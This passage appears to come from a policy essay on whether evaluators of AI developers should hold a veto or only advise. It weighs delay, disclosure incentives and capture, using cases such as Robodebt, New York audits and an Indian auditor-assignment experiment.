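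Delay can do harm. At the Philadelphia hospitals, the near-block on a drug order held up treatment for four patients. But ignoring advice can do more harm than waiting. If the lawyer who questioned Robodebt in 2014 had been able to stop it, the government would have had to ask Parliament for a new law, which might have taken some months. Instead, the unlawful scheme ran for years. Parliament might also have approved the method, and the veto would then have made the scheme lawful without making the debts more accurate.

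Compulsion can also reduce what overseers learn, as Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts. In New York, fear of penalties gave employers a reason to keep unfavorable audits to themselves. But the extra information an evaluator without a veto may get is of little use if nobody acts on it, as with OpenAI's alert in June. The EU separates the two roles: experts issue warnings, and an office can act on them. Companies may not stay candid for long under this design, because they will soon realize that whatever they tell the experts can reach the office.

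A veto also gives others a reason to influence whoever holds it. A company that stands to lose a billion dollars from a stop will spend heavily to prevent one, and a government that can block training could use that power to help a favored company or punish a critic. Advisers come under pressure too, particularly if the company they review pays them. Duflo and colleagues (2013), whose work Wright and colleagues cite, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories polluted less.

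Both groups of factories faced a compulsory audit, so the improvement came from changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors. New York employers choose their own auditors, and AI developers choose their own evaluators. A body with a well-protected veto can still be wrong, as the Dutch court was for years about childcare benefits. A stop could expire after a few weeks unless a second body confirmed it. That would limit the damage from a bad decision, while still making the operator wait long enough for someone else to look at the evidence.
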